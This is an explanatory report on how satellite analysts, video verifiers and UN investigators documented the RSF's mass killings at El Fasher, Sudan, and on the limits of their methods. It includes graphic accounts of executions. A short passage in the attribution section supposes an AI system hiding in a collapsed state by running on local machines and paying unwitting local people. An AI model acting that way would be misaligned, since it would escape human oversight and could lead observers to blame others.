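# How outside observers monitor collapsed states, and whether they could detect an AI system there

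## What outside observers are and what detection requires

An outside observer is a person, team or automated system that monitors a territory without depending on its government. Satellite analysts are the most familiar kind. Others measure internet connections, check videos, count violent incidents, trace malware or investigate arms shipments for the United Nations. Their work matters most where the government can no longer do its own monitoring.

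El Fasher, a city in Darfur, western Sudan, was such a place in October 2025. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, took full control of it on 26 October. By the end of that week, analysts at Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab had found clusters of body-sized objects in satellite images of the city and concluded that mass killing was under way (ABC News, *Blood visible from space in Sudan shows evidence of Darfur genocide*, 2025). No working authority in El Fasher was recording the deaths. Sudan had not held a census in more than a decade, and the war had effectively halted death registration in contested areas (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, *War-time mortality in Sudan*, 2025).

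### What stops working when a state collapses

Political scientists use "collapsed state" in a strict sense. Rotberg (2016), in *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States*, treats collapse as a rare and extreme form of state failure that leaves a "vacuum of authority", after which warlords and other substate actors take over region by region. His examples date from around 2002, when Somalia was his one current case. He classed Sudan, then in an earlier civil war, as merely failed, partly because oil revenue still supported the north. Rotberg (2009), in *Disorder in the Ranks*, would reserve the term for places with no government at all. I. William Zartman's 1995 definition instead emphasizes the breakdown of structure, authority, law and political order. In his account, anarchy need not follow, because power tends to pass down to local groups.

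A collapsed state is a country, or part of one, whose government can no longer police, measure or administer it. This includes territory under a rival armed force, such as RSF-held Darfur. The looser definition suits outside observers, for whom it matters less whether a government exists in law than whether anyone competent is keeping records and will share them.

Collapse in this sense is patchy. Sudan's Central Bureau of Statistics still publishes a monthly inflation rate, which was 45.84 per cent for April 2026 (Radio Dabanga, *Sudan inflation surges to 45.84% as currency weakens further*). Government bodies that fled to Port Sudan at the start of the war have begun moving back to the capital (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan’s Commercial Registrar halts Port Sudan work ahead of Khartoum return*, 2025). For an outside observer, the losses that matter are the routine functions through which a working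 state would come across something odd.

In Rotberg's account of failed states, the ordinary police become paralyzed while gangs take over the streets, so nobody follows up a neighbour's complaint about a guarded building or a stolen generator. A power company that reads its meters knows which customer has started to draw ten times the usual load, but where people run private generators and solar panels, nobody has a record of who uses how much. A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) normally takes reports from foreign counterparts about infected machines and passes them to whoever owns the network. If nobody answers, the foreign team may know the machine's internet address but have no way to reach the person who could unplug it.

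A telecommunications regulator ordinarily knows who operates which equipment and under what licence. In Sudan, this oversight has failed. According to Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024), the country's regulator blocked imports of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but Starlink still became the main provider in RSF areas. Geeska reported that smuggled terminals sold for about $2,500 each and that the RSF charged owners $500 a year in several areas. The RSF therefore presumably has some idea of who owns a terminal, but it has no reason to tell outsiders.

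Statistics offices, unlike the other observers, supply a record of normal life to compare with the present. In many places that record was poor long before the fighting. In *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria*, researchers had to estimate the region's wartime deaths even though Nigeria's death registration system was about 10% complete as of 2017 and its last census was from 2006. An observer there who suspects that too many people are dying must first estimate how many would have died in an ordinary year.

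Outside observers lose information from collapsed states through both disorder and deliberate suppression. Sudan's four telecommunications companies have stopped operating across Darfur, which Sudan Tribune attributes to destroyed towers, fuel shortages and the loss of state control. In El Fasher, RSF fighters also raided homes and a hospital for phones and Starlink equipment, a displaced resident told Darfur24. Deliberate suppression is the harder problem for observers because an armed group will confiscate phones most thoroughly where it has the most to hide.

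### Who watches, and with what

The observers differ in what they collect, how fast they work and how much help they need from people inside the country. The delays below are rough figures for ordinary cases, and any of them can be longer when the subject is hiding.

| Observer | Signal | Typical delay | What it needs from people on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysts | Images of the same place on different dates | Days | Tips on where to look, and testimony to help interpret the images |
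| Video and photo verifiers | Posts from phones | Hours to weeks | Someone to film and a connection to upload |
| Compilers of event datasets | News and local reports of violence | A week or more | Reporters and monitors who can get word out |
| Internet measurement projects | Routing announcements and replies to test messages | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing, beyond equipment with power |
| Foreign cyber teams and security companies | Malware reports and attack traffic | Hours to months | Security software on local machines, and someone to act on a warning |
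| Searchers for hidden data centers | Construction, power supply, heat and light | Weeks to years | Little at first; later, someone who knows what is in the building |
| Phone and platform data analysts | Call records and app locations | Days to weeks | Working phones and towers |
| Aid monitors | Delivery records, phone surveys, site visits | Weeks to months | Local staff, and recipients who can speak freely |
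| UN investigators and sanctions panels | Interviews, documents, weapons, flight and shipping records | Months | Witnesses, inside or across a border |
| Mortality researchers | Surveys, obituaries, lists of the dead | Months to years | Relatives and friends of the dead |

Outside observers face a trade-off between speed and detail. The Yale lab published its third analysis of captured El Fasher within five days of the takeover, according to Middle East Eye (2025). The UN human rights office took until February 2026 to document more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, and warned that the full toll was "undoubtedly significantly higher", according to UN News' *‘Like a scene out of a horror movie’* (2026). OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports that UN investigators drew the figure from interviews with 140 victims and witnesses, whose accounts were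 consistent with satellite imagery and video. Satellite analysts could not have supplied that figure or described what happened inside a particular dormitory, but the interviewers could not have raised an alarm that week.

Observers also depend on people on the ground, as the last column of the table shows, and this is easy to underrate because so much of the work looks remote. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Yale lab, described messages from people in El Fasher that put the dead at 1,200 on a Monday morning and 10,000 by that evening. By Tuesday the lab couldn't reach them. "We assume our ground contacts are dead," he said, in allAfrica's *A Bloodbath Visible From Space*. This dependence also limits what observers can publish. In November 2026 the lab reported that Sudan's army had bombarded the city of El Nahud but withheld the exact locations and the images of damage out of concern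 for civilians there, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026). That choice is defensible, but it means outsiders can't check the finding for themselves.

### The detection chain

Between an event and a response to it lie five steps, and each can fail. Together they make up the detection chain:

1. The event leaves a trace that could reach an outsider (probability p₁).
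2. Someone collects the trace, given that it exists (p₂).
3. Someone notices it, given that it is in the collection (p₃).
4. Someone establishes who or what caused it, given that someone has noticed it (p₄).
5. Someone with the power to act does so, given all of the above (p₅).

The chance of a response is the product:

P(response) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The fourth number is the chance of attributing an event given that an observer has already noticed it. Noticed events tend to be large and blatant, so a team that attributes nine in ten of the events it notices can't assume it would attribute nine in ten of all events.

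Suppose a militia builds a fuel depot beside a desert airstrip. There is a 0.9 chance that the tanks and tyre tracks are plain from above, and a 0.9 chance that a commercial satellite photographs the area on a clear day. The image archive is huge and nobody has a reason to look at that patch of desert, so the chance that an analyst notices the depot is only 0.1. If she does, there is a 0.9 chance that she works out whose it is, and then a 0.9 chance that a government acts on her finding. The overall chance of a response is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.066, which is roughly one in fifteen. If the chance of noticing the depot were also 0.9, the overall chance would be 0.59.

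By the same arithmetic, an observer gains most by improving the weakest step. Improving all four strong steps from 0.9 to 0.99 would be expensive and would raise the chance of a response only to about 0.096. Improving the weak step from 0.1 to 0.5, perhaps with one well-placed tip about the airstrip, would raise that chance to about 0.33. If an organization's weak step is that nobody looks at its images, better cameras will help little.

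The formula multiplies the probabilities of the steps but omits their delays, which add up, so a response counts as a success even if it arrives after the killing has ended. Some responses also don't need the fourth step. Sanctions and prosecutions require identifying who was responsible, but an agency can send food to a hungry district without knowing who burned the crops.

In El Fasher, the last step failed, according to the main observer. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the British parliament, Raymond (2026) stated that his lab had concluded by July 2023 that a full-scale RSF attack on the city and the camps around it was likely. The lab then issued nearly 70 reports during the siege and privately briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The city fell in October 2025. Raymond is a party to the dispute over who was at fault, and the officials might describe the briefings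 differently. Still, the published warnings make it hard to argue that nobody had noticed the threat.

### Missed events, false alarms and base rates

An observer can miss an event, by failing to report something that happened, or raise a false alarm, by reporting something that did not happen or was really something else, as when an analyst mistakes sacks of grain for bodies. An observer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. An analyst who reports every dark shape as a body will miss few bodies but will mistake many sacks for them.

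Missed events can far outnumber recorded ones. Dahab and colleagues used surveys and online obituaries to compile individual records of 2,718 people who died in Khartoum State in the war's first 14 months. From the overlap between their lists, they estimated that about 61,000 people had died there from all causes, with a 95% interval of about 22,000 to 209,000. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) summarized the work as showing that over 90% of the deaths had gone unrecorded. The researchers estimated that about 26,000 of the deaths in the state were violent, more than the 20,178 that ACLED, a widely used dataset of violent incidents, had reported for the whole country. Violent deaths in the state probably did exceed ACLED's national count, but this isn't certain, because the low end of the estimate for violent deaths is about 12,600. It is much more certain that the lists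 missed most of the dead, since even the lowest estimate of total deaths is about eight times the number of records.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the target is among all the cases examined. Suppose an analyst scans ten thousand villages for the three that a militia burned last night. Even if she is rarely wrong about any single village, her mistakes among the thousands that didn't burn can easily outnumber the three real fires. The rarer the target, the less she can trust a single alarm without a second source. Analysts can only guess the base rate for events that nobody has ever counted.

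In a country with working institutions, observers learn of their mistakes because someone visits the place and checks. Such reliable local knowledge is called ground truth, and a collapsed state has little of it, so an analyst may go years without learning which of her findings were wrong. When several groups do measure the same thing, their disagreement may be as much political as technical. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* calls the death toll one of the most politically charged figures to estimate in a conflict. Its example is Darfur in 2003–2004, where researchers ran dozens of mortality surveys, most of them small, and got conflicting results.

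### Noticing, explaining and naming

Observers often treat as one three tasks that need different evidence: noticing an anomaly (a departure from what they expected), explaining it, and identifying who or what was responsible, which is usually called attribution.

The anomaly in the El Fasher images was a large number of new objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long, many with discoloured ground around them. Raymond told ABC News that the Yale analysts concluded they were bodies from their size and shape together with videos from the city. IBTimes UK's *Sudan's El Fasher Satellite Images* noted other analysts' caution that satellite data alone could not establish what the objects were. The case against the RSF rested on further evidence. Vehicles of the type it uses stood near the clusters of objects, and no other armed group controlled that ground at the time.

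The absence of expected activity can also be an anomaly. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that the lab recorded around 90 burial mounds at one El Fasher cemetery from the weeks before the takeover and no new burials in the month after it. Taken alone, the lack of new burials could mean that fewer people were dying, that the neighbourhood was empty, that residents were too frightened to go out and bury anyone, or that soldiers were disposing of bodies elsewhere. The first explanation is hard to believe only because there is other evidence of killing.

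Identifying the RSF was comparatively easy because one armed force held the terrain and its vehicles were parked there. An AI system operating from or inside a collapsed state might run on local machines, route its traffic through local networks, or pay local people who might not know they were working for an AI. The observers in the table might miss this activity, or notice it without realizing that an AI was behind it. An analyst could detect malicious traffic, or a warehouse giving off too much heat, and reasonably attribute it to a militia. That attribution would be partly correct if the militia was involved.

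## Satellite monitoring of mass killing in Darfur

An armed group that confiscates every phone in a city still can't easily stop satellites from photographing the streets. In the 2000s, the US government and human rights groups published before-and-after images of villages that militias had burned in Darfur, but analysts had no standard way of reading such images. Baker and colleagues at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative re-examined imagery of Abyei, a contested town that government-aligned forces sacked in May 2011, to develop a forensic method that others could follow.

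Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab has monitored Sudan's current war since May 2023, combining satellite images with social media posts, news and messages from people on the ground. In September 2023 it reported light-toned objects, probably body bags, at a suspected mass grave in El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, according to the Yale Daily News article *Absolutely harrowing*.

### From a tip to a finding

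The work often starts with a tip that something has happened near a named place. An analyst then searches satellite operators' archives for images of that place from before and after the reported event. The Engine Room's *Satellite Imagery for Human Rights Monitoring* is a practical guide to the search tools, some of them free, that companies such as Airbus offer. If the archives hold nothing recent, the analyst can pay an operator to aim a satellite at the spot on a coming pass, called tasking. The analyst also needs the older image to tell a fresh grave from one that has been there for years.

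Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit time is the gap between satellite passes. The sharpest commercial satellites have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so a body 1.3 to 2 metres long covers roughly four to seven pixels lengthwise and one or two across. An analyst can measure the body at that resolution but can't make out a face or a wound. In a free image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are 10 metres wide, the same body would fill about one per cent of one pixel, too little to be seen.

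| Sensor | Rough resolution | Rough revisit time | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | A day or so, if someone orders the images | Vehicles, graves, bodies, damaged buildings |
| Sentinel-2 optical (free) | 10 m | Five days | Burn scars, crops, vegetation |
| VIIRS and MODIS fire sensors (free) | 375 m to 1 km | A few times a day | Fires that are still burning |
| Radar | Under 1 m to 20 m | Days | New walls and collapsed buildings, at night or under cloud |

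Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The echo depends mostly on the shape and roughness of the ground, not its colour, so a radar image might show a new wall but not a bloodstain. Fire sensors measure heat. They can register a blaze much smaller than a pixel, but they locate it only coarsely, and a thatched hut may burn out between satellite passes. The choice of sensor therefore depends on what an investigator has to prove. *Earth Observation technology's alignment with OHCHR indicators* (Rapach, Riccardi and Wheate, 2024) matches satellite data to the indicators that the UN human rights office uses.

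Analysts then compare images of one place from different dates to find what has appeared, moved or vanished, a step called change detection. Most differences are irrelevant, such as longer shadows, a different satellite angle, or fields that have turned green after rain. Analysts can reduce this clutter by comparing the same season across several years and by using many dates instead of two. They then check the remaining changes against posts, news and testimony.

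Analysts indicate how sure they are of a finding by how they word it. In spring 2024 the Yale lab had visually identified forces "consistent with RSF" moving in the north of El Fasher but had "not yet visually confirmed" reports of RSF movement from the south, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale HRL report*. "Consistent with" means only that the objects look like RSF vehicles, and they could belong to someone else.

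### The burned villages

The RSF's siege of El Fasher began in the farmland that fed the city. Raymond testified that on 16 April 2024 his lab reported arson in nine villages west of El Fasher and declared that the siege had started. In March 2026 the lab published a fuller study, covering 41 farming villages that the RSF had razed between 31 March and 12 June 2024. *Report Offers New Evidence of Starvation Crimes in Darfur* (2026), published by Just Security, sets out the lab's evidence. It was written by two people who had advised the lab unpaid, so it is informed but not independent.

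Smoke over a Darfur village is weak evidence of an attack, since fires also start by accident and farmers burn fields. The lab therefore built a baseline from satellite heat detections for 2019 to 2023. In those years, farmland within two kilometres of the 41 villages accounted for 1.7 per cent of all detections in the wider El Fasher area. In 2024 it accounted for 35 per cent. Using the share was a good choice because a bad year for wildfires would have raised the number of detections across the whole area without concentrating them around these villages. Sharper images also showed gaps between the burned structures, whereas an accidental fire tends to spread from one roof to the next. Attackers returned to at least one village seven times.

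To find out whether anyone had come back, the analysts measured plants. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, and the usual index of greenness, the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), compares the two:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

The index approaches 1 over dense vegetation and stays near 0 over bare soil. In 40 of the 41 villages, plants had grown up where livestock and foot traffic would normally keep the ground clear. The growth exceeded what the area's past rainfall records would predict, which suggests that rain alone did not cause it. The average area of crops within two kilometres of a burned village fell from 7.16 square kilometres to 1.25. Both changes are what one would expect if people were no longer farming or grazing livestock there.

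The signs sometimes conflicted. Analysts saw no daily activity in 28 villages and reduced activity in five. The other eight showed no visible decline, but at least seven of them were also overgrown. The images could not show whether the villagers had died or fled. The two advisers thought the evidence was strong on the destruction of food supplies, but not enough to establish the specific intent that a charge of genocide requires.

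A satellite might record damage from an attack, but it can't record what the attackers say, so evidence about motive has to come from people. Amnesty International interviewed a 17-year-old from the Zaghawa ethnic group whom RSF fighters had captured at his family's farm south of El Fasher in December 2024. One fighter called him the child of a "falangay", a slur for the RSF's perceived enemies, and shot him in the leg. The attackers killed eight of his cousins.

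### The wall and the cemeteries

The encirclement of the city was easier to follow because the wall around it did not move. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), which interviewed 320 victims and witnesses, reported that by late August 2025 the Yale lab had mapped more than 31 kilometres of earthen wall that the RSF had raised since May. A month later the lab published a map of near-total encirclement, which appears in Sudan Tribune's *Siege of Sudan’s El-Fasher escalates with near-total encirclement, Yale report finds* (2025). In October Geeska reported that the barrier was 57 kilometres long.

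A wall's shape alone doesn't show whether it is meant to keep attackers out or residents in. The title of the lab's August report described the RSF as walling in the population to prevent escape. Survivors' accounts supported this interpretation. They told the UN mission that RSF fighters had opened fire on people trying to cross the walls and trenches in October, and had executed the wounded at close range.

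Inside the wall, cemeteries gave the lab a rough measure of how many people were dying. At Al Rahma cemetery in El Fasher, the Yale analysts counted 190 new graves in less than six weeks during the late siege, or more than 30 a week, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025). Counting graves from above can work well where families still bury their dead. For *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Norris, Freemantle and colleagues measured activity at every cemetery they could identify in Aden, Yemen, and compared the resulting estimates with civil registry records.

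The number of new mounds fell sharply after the RSF took the city. Between 25 October and 1 November the lab found only about five at Al Rahma, according to Sudan Tribune's *RSF continues body disposal operations in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). It found none at a second cemetery, in the Daraja Oula neighbourhood, where roughly 90 had appeared in the preceding weeks.

New graves stopped appearing just when the killing peaked, so an automated alarm set to go off when burials rose would not have gone off during the worst week of the siege. The lab could tell that the lack of new graves was significant only because it had been counting them beforehand.

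### Reading the clusters

In images from 26 October to 1 November 2025, the Yale analysts found at least 150 new clusters of objects consistent with human remains. They tracked every site until 28 November, Radio Dabanga reported. They relied on the size of the objects, when they appeared, and nearby reddish ground that later turned brown, as blood does when it oxidizes, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher*.

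The lab recorded 38 patches of discoloration, which attracted much of the attention, and linked 33 of them to clusters. Nearly four in five clusters had no such stain. Vehicles of the kind the RSF uses stood near at least 31 clusters, or about a fifth. For most sites, then, the evidence is their size, their timing and what happened there afterwards.

By late November, 38 per cent of the clusters were no longer visible. *RSF destroying evidence of atrocities in Sudan* (The New Arab, 2025) puts the number at nearly 60. The analysts also recorded at least 20 burned objects and eight patches of disturbed earth. They argued that ordinary debris does not vanish, burn or get buried in this way. This argument is persuasive for the clusters that changed, but weaker for the 90 or so still visible at the end of the month, some of which could be something else. Even so, the main conclusion would hold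 unless many of the clusters had been misidentified. Fighters' social media posts confirmed human remains at some of the locations, and the lab stated with high confidence that the RSF had killed people door to door in Daraja Oula and attacked others as they fled.

An image also can't show whether a dead man was a soldier killed in battle or an executed civilian. The Sudanese army had held El Fasher until that weekend, so some of the dead must have been fighters. Survivors told the UN mission that RSF fighters separated men from their families at the exits and shot the men in groups. The mission concluded that any soldiers the RSF chased down and killed were already out of the fight and therefore protected under the laws of war.

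### Killings that leave little to photograph

Some of the worst killing took place indoors. Witnesses told the UN mission that an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu went through the buildings at El Fasher University, ordering people out of rooms and shooting them. One witness who entered later found 150 to 200 bodies inside. The mission gives an estimate of more than 460 dead at the Saudi Hospital, many of them patients in the wards. Satellites could not image the killings inside the wards, though imagery that the Yale lab analysed indicated that someone had later burned the corpses. The mission also documented widespread rape, which satellites cannot detect, including gang rape in rooms where corpses lay.

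Damage in crowded places is hard to count from satellite images, even when it is in the open. Between 30 August and 10 September 2025, the Yale lab confirmed more than 50 shelling incidents in Abu Shouk, a camp for displaced people on the edge of the city. The lab called this figure "a significant underestimate" because the shelters were so close together.

Cloud obstructed satellite imagery less than it might have. Darfur's rains fall mainly between June and September, and Raymond testified that the roads are then so poor that his lab expected the RSF to approach the city only in the dry season, when skies are also clearer for optical satellites. If the city had fallen in August, or if the same thing had happened somewhere wetter, analysts might have had to rely on radar, and the reddish ground would probably have gone unrecorded.

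The most damaging limit is that the perpetrators can burn or bury a body before the next clear image, so it may never be counted. Raymond expects months of disposal to make a full accounting of the dead impossible. Some burial pits may still be findable, because plants over a grave can grow differently from those around it for years, but someone would have to dig to learn how many people are buried there.

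### Six thousand or sixty thousand

Published estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of ten. Geeska reported that the UN human rights office counted more than 6,000 killings from 25 to 27 October 2025, including at least 4,400 inside the city and 1,600 along the exit routes. In December, Sarah Champion, who chairs the British parliament's international development committee, revealed that an academic at a private briefing had given a "low estimate" of 60,000 deaths in three weeks, according to The Irish Times' *At least 60,000 murdered in Sudanese city, which resembles ‘a slaughterhouse’* (2025). Raymond gave the same figure in writing in June 2026.

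The UN figure is based on interviews that investigators conducted in Sudan's Northern state and eastern Chad, allAfrica reported. Everyone they interviewed had therefore escaped. If fighters killed a whole household, nobody from it survived to be interviewed, so the count is bound to be too low.

Raymond's figure covers October and November, and excludes deaths before the city fell and deaths from hunger and disease. He wrote that "at least as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered", which leaves unclear whether 60,000 is a minimum or a maximum. He based the figure on messages from sources on the ground, UN figures, reports by Sudanese journalists and the 150 clusters, but there is no obvious way to get a count from these.

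The death toll certainly does not come from a satellite count. The lab's December 2025 report said its evidence "cannot be used to estimate the number of people who have died", although the sentence before that put the number of objects "likely in the tens of thousands". Across 150 clusters, 60,000 bodies would average 400 per cluster and 6,000 would average 40. An analyst can't tell from the images which total is right, because only the top of a heap is visible and many of the dead were never in a cluster.

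Missing residents are the other reason to suspect a very high toll. Doctors Without Borders noted that only about 10,000 of an estimated 260,000 people in El Fasher had reached nearby displacement camps, according to JURIST. The Irish Times reported that as many as 150,000 were unaccounted for. It is tempting to find the number of dead by subtraction:

dead = people in the city before − people who escaped − people still there or in detention

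Every term on the right is a guess. A 10 per cent error in the starting population of 260,000 would change the answer by 26,000, more than four times the UN's whole count. The last term is just as uncertain, because a year after the takeover thousands of people were still missing and many were in overcrowded prisons, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

Both figures can be right, because one is a documented minimum for three days and the other is a broad estimate for several weeks. A toll in the tens of thousands is plausible. But outsiders have little evidence to check the specific figure of 60,000, and anyone who quotes it should attribute it to Raymond's judgement rather than to the satellites.

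### El Fasher a year later

For its October 2026 report, the Yale lab used the same method on the city as it had on the villages. It compared vegetation in January to March 2026 with the average for the same months before the war and found an increase of 9.02 per cent, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026). Vegetation was up 13.38 per cent in the south-east of the city but only 2.72 per cent in Daraja Oula, where the RSF and most of the remaining residents are. This difference is better evidence than the overall figure, which a wet year could raise, because rain would have fallen on both districts. Eight of the nine major markets showed no activity, and the analysts found civilian life almost entirely confined to about five square kilometres.

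Survivors and aid workers have since given much the same picture, describing the city as largely abandoned. Diarra (2026), in *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan*, reported these accounts and a count by humanitarian groups of fewer than 70,000 people there. That count is slightly hard to reconcile with an inhabited area of five square kilometres, since nearly 70,000 people there would mean almost 14,000 per square kilometre. Either the district is very crowded, or the true number is well below 70,000, or some people are living quietly in parts of the city that look empty from above.

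The lab's November 2026 report on El Nahud, in West Kordofan, found that many civilians were still in the city. The lab therefore withheld its images and exact locations, presumably because a map of damage and occupied streets would also help whoever was shelling the city. The timing was awkward because false reports that the army had entered El Nahud were circulating the same week, as allAfrica noted.

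### What imagery catches reliably

Satellite analysts are best at detecting things that are large, outdoors and still there on the next clear day, such as burned villages, long walls, bombed buildings, fresh graves, emptied markets and military build-ups. For example, the lab detected a sharp increase in equipment at an Ethiopian army base in Asosa between 23 and 28 August 2026 and published its report that same week, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The lab could see the equipment, but its view that the equipment was linked to a coming RSF attack on Ed Damazin, across the border in Sudan, was an inference about people's intentions.

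Air strikes on known buildings are also fairly easy to confirm, because the analyst knows where to look and usually has an earlier image. Radio Dabanga reported that the lab had confirmed the Sudanese army's attack of 20 March 2026 on a teaching hospital in El Daein, a city the RSF controls. The finding is also evidence that the lab documents crimes by both sides.

Satellites detect mass killing much less reliably. Analysts may see preparations for it, as they did with the wall, and they may see an emptied city afterwards. They see the killing itself only if the perpetrators leave bodies in the open until a satellite passes. The RSF did this at 150 or more sites in El Fasher. The skies were clear, and a team that had been watching the city for two years was waiting for the images.

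## Verifying videos and photographs posted from war zones

Satellite analysts could find clusters of bodies around El Fasher, but they could not see who the shooters were or hear what they said before firing. Some of the killers supplied that evidence in videos that circulated on Telegram, TikTok, Facebook and X from 26 October 2025. The videos showed RSF fighters rounding up people fleeing the city, taunting them and shooting some of them.

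Open-source investigators check publicly posted videos and photographs, and often call their field OSINT, for open-source intelligence. The field became prominent around the Arab Spring of 2011 and during the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person had become too dangerous, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes*.

### From a clip to evidence

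An investigator saves a clip before studying it, because it may soon disappear. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, advises reporters to save newsworthy video immediately and in its original form. A careful investigator also notes the web address, the account and the time, and computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. If anyone later alters a single frame, the hash will no longer match. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the investigator saved it, so the clip could still have been forged before then.

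Investigators next look for the earliest upload, since whoever posted it may have filmed the footage or know who did. The investigative group Bellingcat searches Google and Yandex for earlier copies of an image and extracts any metadata left in the file, according to The Verge. Sometimes these checks are enough to show that a claim is false. One video said to show an explosion at an Israeli nuclear facility actually showed a Ukrainian ammunition depot almost ten years earlier.

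Geolocation means working out where the camera was. Captions, accents and shop signs suggest a district, and the investigator searches satellite images of it for the arrangement of buildings, trees, roads and hills shown in the video or photograph. A mosque beside a water tower proves little, since many towns have both. If a bend in the road and a gap in a wall are also in the same positions relative to them, a chance match is unlikely.

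Chronolocation means working out when someone filmed the clip. Shadows give the sun's height:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = height of object / length of its shadow

Free tools such as SunCalc calculate the sun's position for any place, date and time. An investigator who knows the place and date can look for the time that matches the shadows in an image, using their direction to tell morning from afternoon. The sun follows almost the same path on two dates each year, so investigators can't determine the date from shadows alone. They also look for rain, fresh damage, new tyre tracks, or smoke that matches a burn scar in a dated satellite image.

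Identifying the people on screen usually takes several weak clues. In Bellingcat's *Civilians Trapped in Al Fashir as Rapid Support Forces Advance* (2024), investigators recognized the RSF's usual three-colour desert camouflage and what appeared to be a Russian-made Kornet anti-tank missile, which the RSF was already known to have. Middle East Eye's *RSF fighters film themselves massacring Sudanese fleeing el-Fasher* relied partly on the fighters' Darfuri dialect. None of these clues identifies an individual. The BBC ran images of fighters from another massacre through facial recognition software and got no matches. Good investigators also avoid claiming more than the evidence supports. GIJN describes a team that followed one man by his haircut across several videos, lost sight of him for a few frames, and so did not say it was the same man.

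A court will also want to know who has handled the file. The International Criminal Court asks for the chain of custody in chronological order, with the identity of the source and the original author, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. After more than 150 consultations, the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, drew up a common standard, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). It divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat these phases as one discovery leads to another. They should document each phase, including their search terms and starting assumptions, so that a judge or an opposing lawyer can follow what they did. The protocol doesn't recommend particular software, which is sensible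 because the tools change quickly.

### The convoy at the wall

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) runs a monitoring project called Sudan Witness. CIR's *El Fasher* (2026) reconstructs the city's capture. One of its most complete sequences concerns a convoy that apparently tried to escape on 27 October.

A satellite image from 10:56 the previous morning shows about 31 pickups and white vehicles near El Fasher airport, with a crowd of people. They were not there on 19 October and were gone by 31 October. In a video from 27 October, armed men exchange fire from behind the earthen wall, about 12 kilometres north-west of the army base that the RSF had just captured. A pro-army Facebook account did not post the video until 12 November, so the upload date did not show when the fight happened.

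CIR's analysts matched the vegetation beyond the wall to satellite images, and the skyline to a mountain, Jebel Wana, using software that draws the horizon as seen from a chosen point. The man filming says the date is Monday, 27 October. The analysts used the ratio of a tree's height to the length of its shadow to estimate the time as about 07:09, within a range of 06:30 to 07:30. Shadows shorten so quickly after sunrise that even a rough measurement gives a fairly narrow range of times. At that place and date, a one-metre post casts a shadow of roughly 16 metres at 06:30, 4.5 metres at 07:09 and just over 3 metres at 07:30.

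A pro-RSF TikTok account posted drone footage of the vehicles at the same spot. Later clips show more than 100 bodies around burning vehicles. The analysts recognized two of them from the earlier fighting, one a Land Cruiser with widened wheels and a raised air intake. Satellite images show 31 vehicles at the wall, almost exactly the number counted near the airport. CIR concluded that this was the same convoy, probably carrying fighters allied with the army and possibly civilians. The similar counts are good evidence, but the first was approximate and nobody tracked the convoy between the two places.

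Killing armed opponents in battle is generally lawful, so the bodies around the vehicles do not by themselves prove a crime. The execution videos are much stronger evidence of one. CIR found ten videos in which armed fighters shoot unarmed men in civilian clothes, and verified six. Five of the ten were filmed near the wall and together show fighters shooting 16 men, some already injured. Abu Lulu, the commander whom witnesses also placed at El Fasher University, takes part in four of those five. In three, he talks to a total of 14 men sitting or lying on the ground before he and others in RSF uniform open fire.

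A satellite image would have shown those 16 men only as a few more shapes among the hundred. The videos show Abu Lulu's face, and they show that the men were alive and unarmed when the fighters shot them.

### What the fighters said

Speech in the footage gives some evidence of motive. CIR matched 15 videos of detainees from three places on the road to Gurnei, north-west of El Fasher, by comparing people's clothing and belongings. It estimated that the RSF had detained more than 700 people there, most of them men. In one clip, an RSF major tells a seated crowd, none of them armed or in uniform, that they are all soldiers. In another, a fighter forces captives at gunpoint to say "we're all militants" and then kills them. Another commander calls detainees slaves and donkeys and tells them they will die that way.

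Videos can contain quite specific evidence of motive. The BBC investigated the RSF's massacre at al-Seriha, a village in central Sudan, which followed the commander Abu Aqla Keikal's defection to the army in October 2024. In one video from the village, a guard addresses Keikal by name and tells him to look at "your people". That remark would be hard to explain if the attack were unrelated to his defection.

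Recordings like these are much weaker evidence against leaders who don't appear in them. CIR identified the RSF's deputy commander, Abdulrahim Dagalo, at the captured army base on 26 October and judged it "highly likely" that commanders there knew of attacks on civilians. That is plausible, but his presence there doesn't show that he ordered anything. Insiders can provide some of the missing evidence. Two RSF sources told reporters that the killing was at least partly based on ethnicity, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of Al Fashir*.

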